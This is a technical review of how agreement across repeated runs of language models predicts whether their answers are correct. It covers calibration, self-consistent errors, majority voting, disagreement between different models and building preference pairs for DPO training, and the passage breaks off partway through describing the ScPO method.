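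Label errors matter more when a model is accurate. Automatic grading marked 14 of DeepSeek's 100 answers wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked these by hand, found that four were right, and dropped one disputed question, which removed over a third of the apparent errors. Without that check, right answers given with high confidence would have counted as confident mistakes. Pandey and colleagues also relied on automatic matching for their factual questions, but the Apple model got more than half of them wrong, so a few bad labels would have changed the result much less.

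The evidence from both studies is limited. Claude Sonnet 5 made only eight errors, so a single error can move its AUROC by up to 0.125. Averaging stated confidence with agreement raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.926, but neither change was statistically reliable. Pandey and colleagues also had the Apple model decline to answer when its samples disagreed. On 103 factual questions, this raised the accuracy of its answers from 42.7% to 82.8%, but it answered only 28.2% of the questions. On questions with a false premise, the share of confident made-up answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. The model should have declined every question in that test, so a rule that declined everything would have reduced the share to zero.

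Stated confidence is worth testing first on a current large model because it takes little compute, but it depends on how the user asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of them. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters to express their confidence as a number, as a verbal label, and as a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher.

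### Agreement and token probabilities

Users who can see token probabilities have another cheap option, which is to score an answer by the probability the model gave to its whole text. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared this with stated confidence and agreement on Llama 3.2 3B at T = 0.7. Their agreement score was the average similarity in meaning between pairs of five samples. They also tested CoCoA, a method that multiplies an uncertainty based on the answer's probability by its average dissimilarity from ten samples. The AUROC figures were:

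| Dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement | Answer probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (answers from a supplied passage) | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | not reported | 0.838 | 0.786 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.646 | not reported | 0.673 | 0.687 |

Answer probability predicted correctness better than agreement did on both datasets with figures for the two methods. The comparison is inexact, though, because the model was right 61% of the time on TriviaQA in the answer-probability test and 51% in the agreement test, so the two tests used different answers. The experiment also covers only one small model.

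For models that reason at length, agreement seems to predict correct answers better than other signals do. Althoubi tested twelve signals on eight open models, and agreement was the best single predictor. A combination of six signals, including answer probability, did no better than agreement on the four question sets that Althoubi had not used to fit it. In Qwen3-8B, right answers tended to have a higher probability than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but a lower probability when it was on. One likely reason is that the earlier text has already settled the final answer, as in Bigelow and colleagues' examples.

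How well a confidence score predicts a correct answer can also depend on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports results on *AfriMMLU*, a multiple-choice exam in English and several African languages. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.83 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, while stated confidence had 0.68 and 0.55. A score that works well in English therefore needs a separate test in any other language.

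### Why a useful ranking can be badly calibrated

An agreement of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of being right. Suppose someone samples ten runs on each of 200 questions with known answers and gets these results:

| Agreement | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |

Ranking answers by agreement is useful, with an AUROC of 0.77. But agreement is higher than accuracy at every level, and the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.275. The Brier score is 0.265. Assigning every question a confidence of 0.575, the overall share of right answers, gives a better score of 0.244.

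The remedy is to replace each level of agreement with the share of right answers at that level, so 1.0 becomes 0.80, 0.8 becomes 0.50 and 0.6 becomes 0.20. The order of the questions stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.77, but the Brier score falls to 0.18. At the earlier threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one gains. Someone using raw agreement would act on all 100 unanimous answers, gaining 80 and losing 180, while someone using the recalibrated figures would act on none.

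A decomposition of the Brier score explains the difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b (c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b (a_b - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

N is the total number of questions, n_b is the number at confidence level b, c_b is the confidence at that level, a_b is the share of those questions answered correctly, and ā is the share of all questions answered correctly. In the example, the three terms are 0.083, 0.062 and 0.244. Recalibration removes the first term but can't increase the second, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels.

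Ghosh and colleagues found this trade-off in real data. On 842 questions, agreement across ten samples had a higher calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence, 0.070 against 0.037. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, just as a forecaster can look well calibrated by predicting the average chance of rain every day. The study tested only small models.

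With more than a few levels of agreement, some will contain too few questions for a reliable share. In the example, the 0.20 for the lowest group has a standard error of about 0.06. *Histogram binning* deals with this by merging nearby levels. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve instead,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wC+b)}}$$

where C is agreement and w and b are two numbers chosen to match the right and wrong answers in the labelled set. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that can only stay level or rise. Whichever method someone uses, they have to check it on questions that played no part in the fitting, since the example's corrected shares match its own 200 questions by construction.

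One curve for all questions can still mislead if a model is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) addresses this by fitting a separate Platt curve to each cluster of similar examples. This requires more labels, because each cluster needs enough to fit its own curve.

A curve fitted on one model does not necessarily suit another, either. Althoubi fitted a combined score on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models, where its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo 3 itself. Rankings usually held up much better than calibration in such transfers, with an AUROC above 0.8 in five of six cases.

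*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that needs no labelled questions. It uses isotonic regression to predict agreement from a score that takes less compute, which saves runs when the user has many questions. But the regression is fitted to how often a model repeats an answer, not how often the answer is right, so its predictions overstate accuracy wherever agreement does.

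### Tests on the newest models

High accuracy makes the latest models difficult to test. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors on a specialist medical exam to measure how well their answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Luna made four errors in Spanish and four in English. Flagging every answer with a probability below 0.90 for review caught three of the Spanish errors and all four English ones, but also flagged 34 correct answers in Spanish and 41 in English. The paper tested token probability, so it provides little evidence about agreement.

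Models can still get easy questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models, most released since late July 2026, 544 simple tasks such as counting objects in a picture, and ran each task six times. The top five models were right in 96% to 98% of runs. Across all 18 models, the 5,552 wrong answers came from 1,492 combinations of model and task, so when a model missed a task at least once, it got it wrong in an average of 3.7 of the six runs. Repeating a task would reveal a problem when some of the runs are right, but the published totals don't show how often a model gave the same wrong answer every time.

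Newer models may also give the same answer more often when sampled repeatedly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on finding the step where an AI agent's failed attempt went wrong. GPT-6 models gave the same answer in all three passes on most attempts, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 did so on fewer than half. An agreement cut-off chosen for an older model may therefore accept nearly all of a newer model's answers.

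### Where agreement has worked best

The clearest successes are on maths problems with open-ended answers. Althoubi sampled eight runs per question at T = 0.6 from Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement was:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.939 |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of a single run from about 85% to 95% but made agreement slightly less predictive of a correct answer. MATH-500's wide range of difficulty probably made agreement more predictive in both cases, because separating easy problems from hard ones can be enough to predict correctness well. On GPQA Diamond, where all the questions are hard, the same two models had AUROCs of 0.742 and 0.773 with reasoning on.

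Lucky guesses put a ceiling on the AUROC for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If c is the chance of a correct guess, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. No score based on the model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the best possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

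Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions. With four options, this means that about 82% of its answers were guesses, including 53% of the right ones. The ceiling on its AUROC is then 0.735, so the 0.605 it reached is less poor than it looks. However, the ceiling for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on is 0.927, well above the 0.773 it reached, so guessing explains only part of the difference between multiple-choice questions and maths.

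Checking whether all the runs agree can be useful when a model makes a fair number of errors. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five runs at T = 0.7 from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 130 prompts were maths problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a fixed format or other constraint. The answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five runs agreed and 61.6% of the time when they didn't. But 40 of the 101 wrong answers were unanimous.

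The highest AUROC in that study was 0.963, on the constraint prompts. A program checked whether each output met the constraint, and the score measured how much those pass/fail results varied. Anyone able to compute that score would already know which outputs were right, so the result isn't good evidence that agreement predicts correctness. The AUROC was 0.656 on multiple choice and 0.680 on maths, although the maths figure rests on only 12 errors.

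Agreement describes the most common answer, so it is a better guide to whether that answer is correct than to whether one from a separate run is. When Pandey and colleagues graded the most common answer, agreement had an AUROC of 0.87 on maths problems, compared with 0.789 when they graded a single response. On trivia the difference was small, 0.77 against 0.749.

Agreement is most useful for ranking questions by how likely the model's answers are to be correct. It works best when the questions vary in difficulty and have many possible answers, the model's runs disagree on a fair share of them, and the user returns the most common answer. To treat agreement as a probability, the user also needs a few hundred labelled questions of the same kind, answered by the same model at the same settings.

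## When every run gives the same wrong answer

Sampling more runs makes the measured agreement more precise, but it can't show whether the answer the runs agree on is correct. As the number of runs K grows, agreement settles on the probability of the model's most common answer:

$$\text{agreement} \;\to\; \max_a P_T(a \mid x) \quad \text{as } K \to \infty$$

The right-hand side depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature, but not on which answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.95 and a particular wrong answer to another with the same probability. Its runs will agree about equally often on both questions, so sampling more won't show which answer is wrong.

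More runs do help up to a point, because they weed out questions on which the first few runs agreed by luck. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two options each. It always answers 70 of them correctly and always gets 6 wrong. On the other 24 it gives its favourite answer with probability 0.7, and that favourite is right on 12 and wrong on 12. On average, the results are:

| Runs per question | Questions with unanimous runs | Share of those that are wrong |
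|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18.0% |
| 5 | 80 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 77 | 8.3% |
| Unlimited | 76 | 7.9% |

Ten runs give nearly all of the benefit of repeated sampling. The remaining 7.9% consists of self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives in every run.

### How common these errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a working definition of self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer, sampled 15 more at T = 0.5, and compared their meanings using two-way entailment. A wrong greedy answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers matched in meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

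They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger, and checking whether the runs agree does not catch them.

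Some of this trend may come from the definition, which requires the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. A wrong answer with probability 0.9 will appear in all 15 about 21% of the time, and one with probability 0.99 about 86% of the time. If larger models concentrate their probabilities more at T = 0.5, more of their errors will meet the definition even if they have not learned more falsehoods. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may differ in current ones.

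Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error. The AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ were:

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe with a second model added | 0.83 | 0.94 |

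The low AUROC for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer in the test has zero entropy, a right answer can at best tie with it. A right answer with even one sample that has a different meaning looks less reliable than the errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The drop for the other scores is more informative because the definition doesn't force it. When the model always gives the same wrong answer, it also tends to assign that answer a high token probability and rate it as true.

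A probe is a small classifier that learns, from answers already marked right or wrong, to predict errors from a model's internal activations. As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose showing the question and answer to a second model, training another probe on that model's activations, and averaging the two predictions with a weight chosen on validation data. The second model can be smaller than the first. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. When Qwen2.5-72B was the second model, the best weight for the first model's probe was zero. The method needs labelled answers and access to activations, so people who use commercial models through text alone can't apply it.

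### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Tan and colleagues left the cause of self-consistent errors open. Althoubi tested whether step-by-step reasoning contributes to them. Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in training data and size as well, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 models can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so Althoubi compared the two modes in Qwen3 models of two sizes. Althoubi also ran a less tightly controlled check with two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that don't. Counting each Qwen3 model once per mode, there were eight models. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

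The measure was the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from a problem's runs are the same. If n runs are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four runs are wrong and three of them match, it is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. A high value is bad for voting, because wrong votes that pile up on one answer can beat the right one. Averaged over problems with at least two wrong runs, the results were:

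| Question set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (school maths competition) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option exam) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, and the evidence lies in that consistency, because four of the ten confidence intervals include zero. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the index would rise in all ten by chance about once in 1,024 experiments. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they come from only two models answering the same questions.

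Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they made errors on different problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong runs on 117 problems without reasoning and on 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong runs in both conditions. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

One plausible explanation is that reasoning removes careless slips, which lead to many different wrong answers, but leaves misunderstandings, which lead to the same wrong answer each time. The experiment doesn't test this.

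These results suggest that voting should help reasoning models less, but on MATH-500, voting over eight runs instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and other models. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the other four, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct.

The concentration of errors did little visible harm because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which a wrong answer could win the vote. The share of problems with at most three correct runs out of eight fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, a 2.7-fold reduction. The reduction ranged from 1.4-fold on GPQA Diamond to 6.5-fold on AMC. Althoubi describes these as the problems that voting can decide, which is slightly too broad because they include problems with no correct runs.

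When at least one run was right but most were wrong, voting still produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. A lower rate for reasoning models would be expected if their wrong answers match each other more often, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Giving more weight to confident runs didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five question sets, and after correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote. Even before correction, only five reached the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 that chance alone could produce. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting can't correct a self-consistent error, because when every run gives the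 same answer, that answer wins whatever the weights are.

### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often a vote does worse than a single run. Two small models without built-in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions at least 64 times at T = 0.7. A vote over 64 runs lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

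Both results can hold because voting can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the question. If a single run is right with probability p, a vote over many runs moves that probability close to 1 when the right answer is the model's most common one, and close to 0 otherwise.

Suppose that on six of ten questions, the right answer has probability 0.2 and some wrong answer is more common. On the other four, the right answer has probability 0.6. A single run is right 36% of the time on average, and a vote over many runs is right 40% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of the six questions and raises it by 40 points on each of the other four.

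With four options, the possible gains from voting are also larger than the possible losses. A right answer can win with just over a quarter of the votes, which would raise accuracy on that question by almost 75 points, but it can't lose with more than half of them, so accuracy can fall by at most 50. The extremes in Bahuguna's data fit this pattern. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

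The 56.6% therefore mostly measures how often Qwen's most common answer is wrong. The vote was wrong on 63.1% of the questions, and most of the difference should be questions that Qwen never answered correctly, where accuracy was already zero and could not fall. The average is a better guide to whether to vote on new questions, and on this test it slightly favours voting. The case is weaker on the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to confirm the result, where Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting.

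To decide which questions to vote on, Bahuguna drew eight runs per question, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 runs. This used 40 to 46 runs per question on average and matched the accuracy of always using 64, so it saved computation but did not avoid the harm. Even when at least three quarters of all the runs agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 did about as well in Ding's audit, where it was wrong on 48% of such questions. Llama's majority answer was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on the questions with the least agreement, although Llama was guessing on much of the test.

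Runs that disagreed with the majority weren't noticeably less confident, either. In a second set of 12,672 runs from Qwen, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely letter. In the disagreeing runs, the median odds in favor of the chosen letter were more than 700 million to one. Among runs of the same question, these odds didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model's reasoning has evidently settled the choice before it writes the letter.

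### Where agreement on a wrong answer comes from

When most runs agree on a wrong answer, the simplest explanation is that each run independently draws from a lopsided answer distribution. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether this is enough to account for the agreement. They worked with batches of 32 or 50 runs per question, with several batches for most questions:

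1. Take a batch whose most common answer is wrong, and record its agreement.
2. From the other batches on the same question, estimate how often the model is right and how it divides its wrong answers.
3. Simulate many batches by drawing runs independently from those estimated probabilities.
4. Keep the simulated batches with a wrong majority, and divide their average agreement by the observed figure.

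A ratio of 1 means that a stable preference for certain answers to that question explains all of the agreement. A lower ratio leaves some unexplained. For five open Qwen and Gemma models, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both GPQA and AIME. In simulations, estimating the preferences from only a few batches produced the slight excess over 1. These models' agreement on wrong answers matches the convergence argument's prediction, though the analysis doesn't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

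For the three sizes of GPT-4.1, the ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. We can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI's models have an extra source of shared error, because the GPT-4.1 runs also used a different sampling procedure. They came from Ding's 53 participants, who each wrote their own prompts, while the open models all answered under one fixed procedure.

Differences between prompts could produce a low ratio by themselves. Suppose half of the prompts lead a model to one wrong answer in 90% of runs, and the other half lead it to a second wrong answer just as often. Each batch has an agreement of about 0.9. Pooling many prompts makes the two answers look equally likely, so simulated batches of 50 runs have an average agreement of 0.56, and the ratio is 0.62.

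Other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. When they let the preferences vary from batch to batch, the simulated agreement on AIME was higher than the observed agreement. When at least 98% of GPT-4.1 mini's runs in one GPQA batch agreed, the most common answer in a paired batch was different 17% of the time. That would almost never happen if both batches came from the same answer distribution. Testing GPT-4.1 under the fixed procedure would settle the question.

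### Wide spread with nothing wrong

The spread can also mislead in the opposite way, because answers can vary when none of them is wrong. For example, "Which film won Best Picture for 2020?" has two defensible answers, since *Parasite* won at the ceremony held in 2020 and *Nomadland* won the award for films of 2020. A model that splits evenly between them has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as one that splits evenly between a right answer and a wrong one.

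One way to find the source of the spread is to write out each reading of the question and sample several answers to each. If the answers agree within each reading and differ only between readings, the spread comes from the question. If they still vary once the meaning is clear, the spread probably reflects the model's uncertainty. The same split into variation within and between groups applies to temperatures and wordings.

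For some tasks, the user wants a spread of answers, so high agreement would be a fault. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests whether models can produce random values that follow a given distribution. Higher temperatures brought the outputs closer to the target distribution for all three models in its temperature test, but they also made the small model OLMo-3 7B produce more values outside the permitted range.

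Low spread doesn't prove that a question has only one good answer. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on questions that people answer differently. With repeated sampling at T = 1, the variation in answers was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. A user who saw only the Claude runs might think that these questions had settled answers.

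*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for requests to name people in a given profession, where many answers are valid. All ten models produced more distinct valid names with a prompting method that encouraged variety than over ten ordinary runs. The models could name other people, but those names seldom appeared in repeated sampling.

### Asking a different model

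The most common reply to self-consistent errors is to compare answers from different models, in the hope that they don't share the same mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score that needs only text:

1. Sample answers from the model under test and from several others of similar ability.
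2. Measure how similar in meaning the model's own answers are to one another. One minus the average is its own uncertainty.
3. Measure how similar its answers are to those of the other models. One minus that average is the total uncertainty.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second to get the part due to disagreement between models.

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the other models' answers, its own uncertainty is 0.05 and the total uncertainty is 0.60. Repeated sampling of that model alone would show only the 0.05, which would make the answer look reliable.

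Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on ten tasks with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the number of runs equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 0.14 on CoQA. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the wrong ones showed clearly more disagreement with other models than the right ones did.

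The score also helped with two larger models, now outdated, on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score helps least when there are many valid answers. Two good summaries of an article can differ greatly, so disagreement between models is no better than disagreement between runs for telling errors from legitimate variety.

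This depends on how often different models make the same mistake, and the published figures seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also quote this figure.

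The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% figure also includes questions that one of them got right. If a second model missed a sixth of the questions the first one missed, and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it would match 10% of the first model's wrong answers. The types of question also differ, and multiple-choice questions have few possible wrong answers.

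Evidence from other tests mostly shows substantial overlap:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that accurate models shared more errors than weaker ones. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.
- In an older test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got 160 MMLU-Pro questions wrong. If they had picked among the nine wrong options at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.
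- In *EpiLens* (2026), two Gemini 2.5 models labelled 122 scientific papers five times each. The larger model got the geography label wrong at least once on 12 papers, and the smaller one did so on 11 of the same 12. If their errors were unrelated, one would expect an overlap of about two.
- Bahuguna summarises a study of financial questions by a different Zhang and colleagues. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered about nine in ten correctly, but they shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as chance would predict.

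People often try to reduce this overlap by choosing a second model from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why that may achieve little. They had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

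$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For a first model that accepts 20% of false claims, this gives:

| Second model's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The correlations in the example are averages measured by Gorbett and colleagues, 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and used probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time in pairs from different families and 9.8% of the time in pairs from the same family. Another type of probe slightly reversed the result, with 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family. In the example, halving the second model's error rate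 helps more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, so a more accurate second model is usually a better choice than one from another company.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs neither labels nor a better model. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for instance whether 61 is less than 72 and whether 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. With an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models' text answers accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check can't catch models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

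Asking a model to review its own answer gives even less independent evidence. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that models whose reviews matched their earlier answers more closely also repeated more physician-confirmed mistakes.

If two models disagree on a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that they're right, so a second model is most useful for deciding which of the first model's unanimous answers a person should check. The same check matters when someone plans to use majority answers as training data.

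### Whether a higher temperature exposes unanimous errors

Some errors are unanimous only because the temperature is low. Suppose a question comes down to two tokens and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.999 at T = 1. Ten runs have a 1% chance of including the right answer at T = 1, about 9% at T = 1.5 and 27% at T = 2. If the token with a probability of 0.999 were the right one, the wrong answer would appear at the same rates. Raising the temperature separates errors from right answers only if the errors have lower probabilities at T = 1, as when a wrong answer has a probability of 0.99 and a right one 0.9999.

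High temperatures also introduce errors. As temperature rises, invalid tokens as a group gain probability much faster than valid alternatives, according to the web page for *Sampling More, Getting Less*. A dissenting answer at T = 1.5 may therefore be a random error and provide little evidence about the answer it contradicts.

The available experiments suggest that temperature has a limited effect on a model's answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four open models answered 1,094 questions at T = 0 and T = 1, and the share with complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Individual answers could still have changed in both directions, because the comparison covers only the totals. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* likewise found that raising Gemini 3's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 had little effect on the variety of its answers.

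In tests by Wu and colleagues, models solved some hard problems only at certain temperatures. That finding is little help here, because ten runs on such a problem would almost never include a success.

None of these experiments tests the question directly. To do so, someone would collect questions that get the same answer in every run at T = 0.5, sample them again at T = 1 and T = 1.5, and check whether different answers appear more often when the original answer was wrong than when it was right. If they appear equally often in both cases, the higher temperature has only added noise.

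Changing the prompt may reveal more than raising the temperature. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the best pass@100 with varied instructions was 2.6% higher than the best from ordinary sampling at any temperature tested. Some of the varied prompts therefore led to right answers that repeated sampling had missed, though picking them out still takes a reliable checker. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options is easy, and in Ding's test it exposed answers that depended on the order of the options.

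## Building preference data from repeated runs

Repeated runs can also supply training data. A developer samples several responses to one prompt, scores them, and forms a preference pair by marking a better one as chosen and a worse one as rejected. The developer then trains the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. This method needs some spread in the responses, because if they are all alike, none is better than another.

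In earlier recipes, people judged the responses. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's annotators picked the better of two responses. Meta sampled the two from different versions of the model and varied the temperature to make them differ more. Many later recipes replace the annotators with a reward model (a model that scores each response for quality), another language model acting as a judge, or a majority vote.

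### How a pair changes the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used way to train on such pairs. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, give its loss, which for a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

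Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how much a change in probability counts.

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.5, the expression in the brackets becomes 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41.

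Only the difference between the two responses affects this loss. If they are identical, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing. If they share an opening, the probabilities of the shared tokens cancel, so the training signal starts at the token where the runs diverge. If they reach the same answer in different words, the model can learn only to prefer certain wording.

A large difference between the two responses in a pair isn't enough, because some of it may be irrelevant to quality. Huang and Goyal built pairs in which Gemma-2-9B always wrote the chosen response and the weaker Mistral-7B the rejected one, but the two models also differed in style, such as in how often they used emojis. Training a small Llama 3.2 model on these pairs lowered its win rate from 14.2% to 10.3% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. Training it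 on pairs of its own responses, ranked by a reward model, raised the win rate to 22.8% instead. Two responses from one model are mostly alike in style, so their differences are more likely to reflect quality.

### Votes in place of labels

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used agreement to build the pairs. Their method, ScPO, needs no correct answers for the training problems:

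1. Sample eight responses to a problem at T = 0.7 and extract the final answers.
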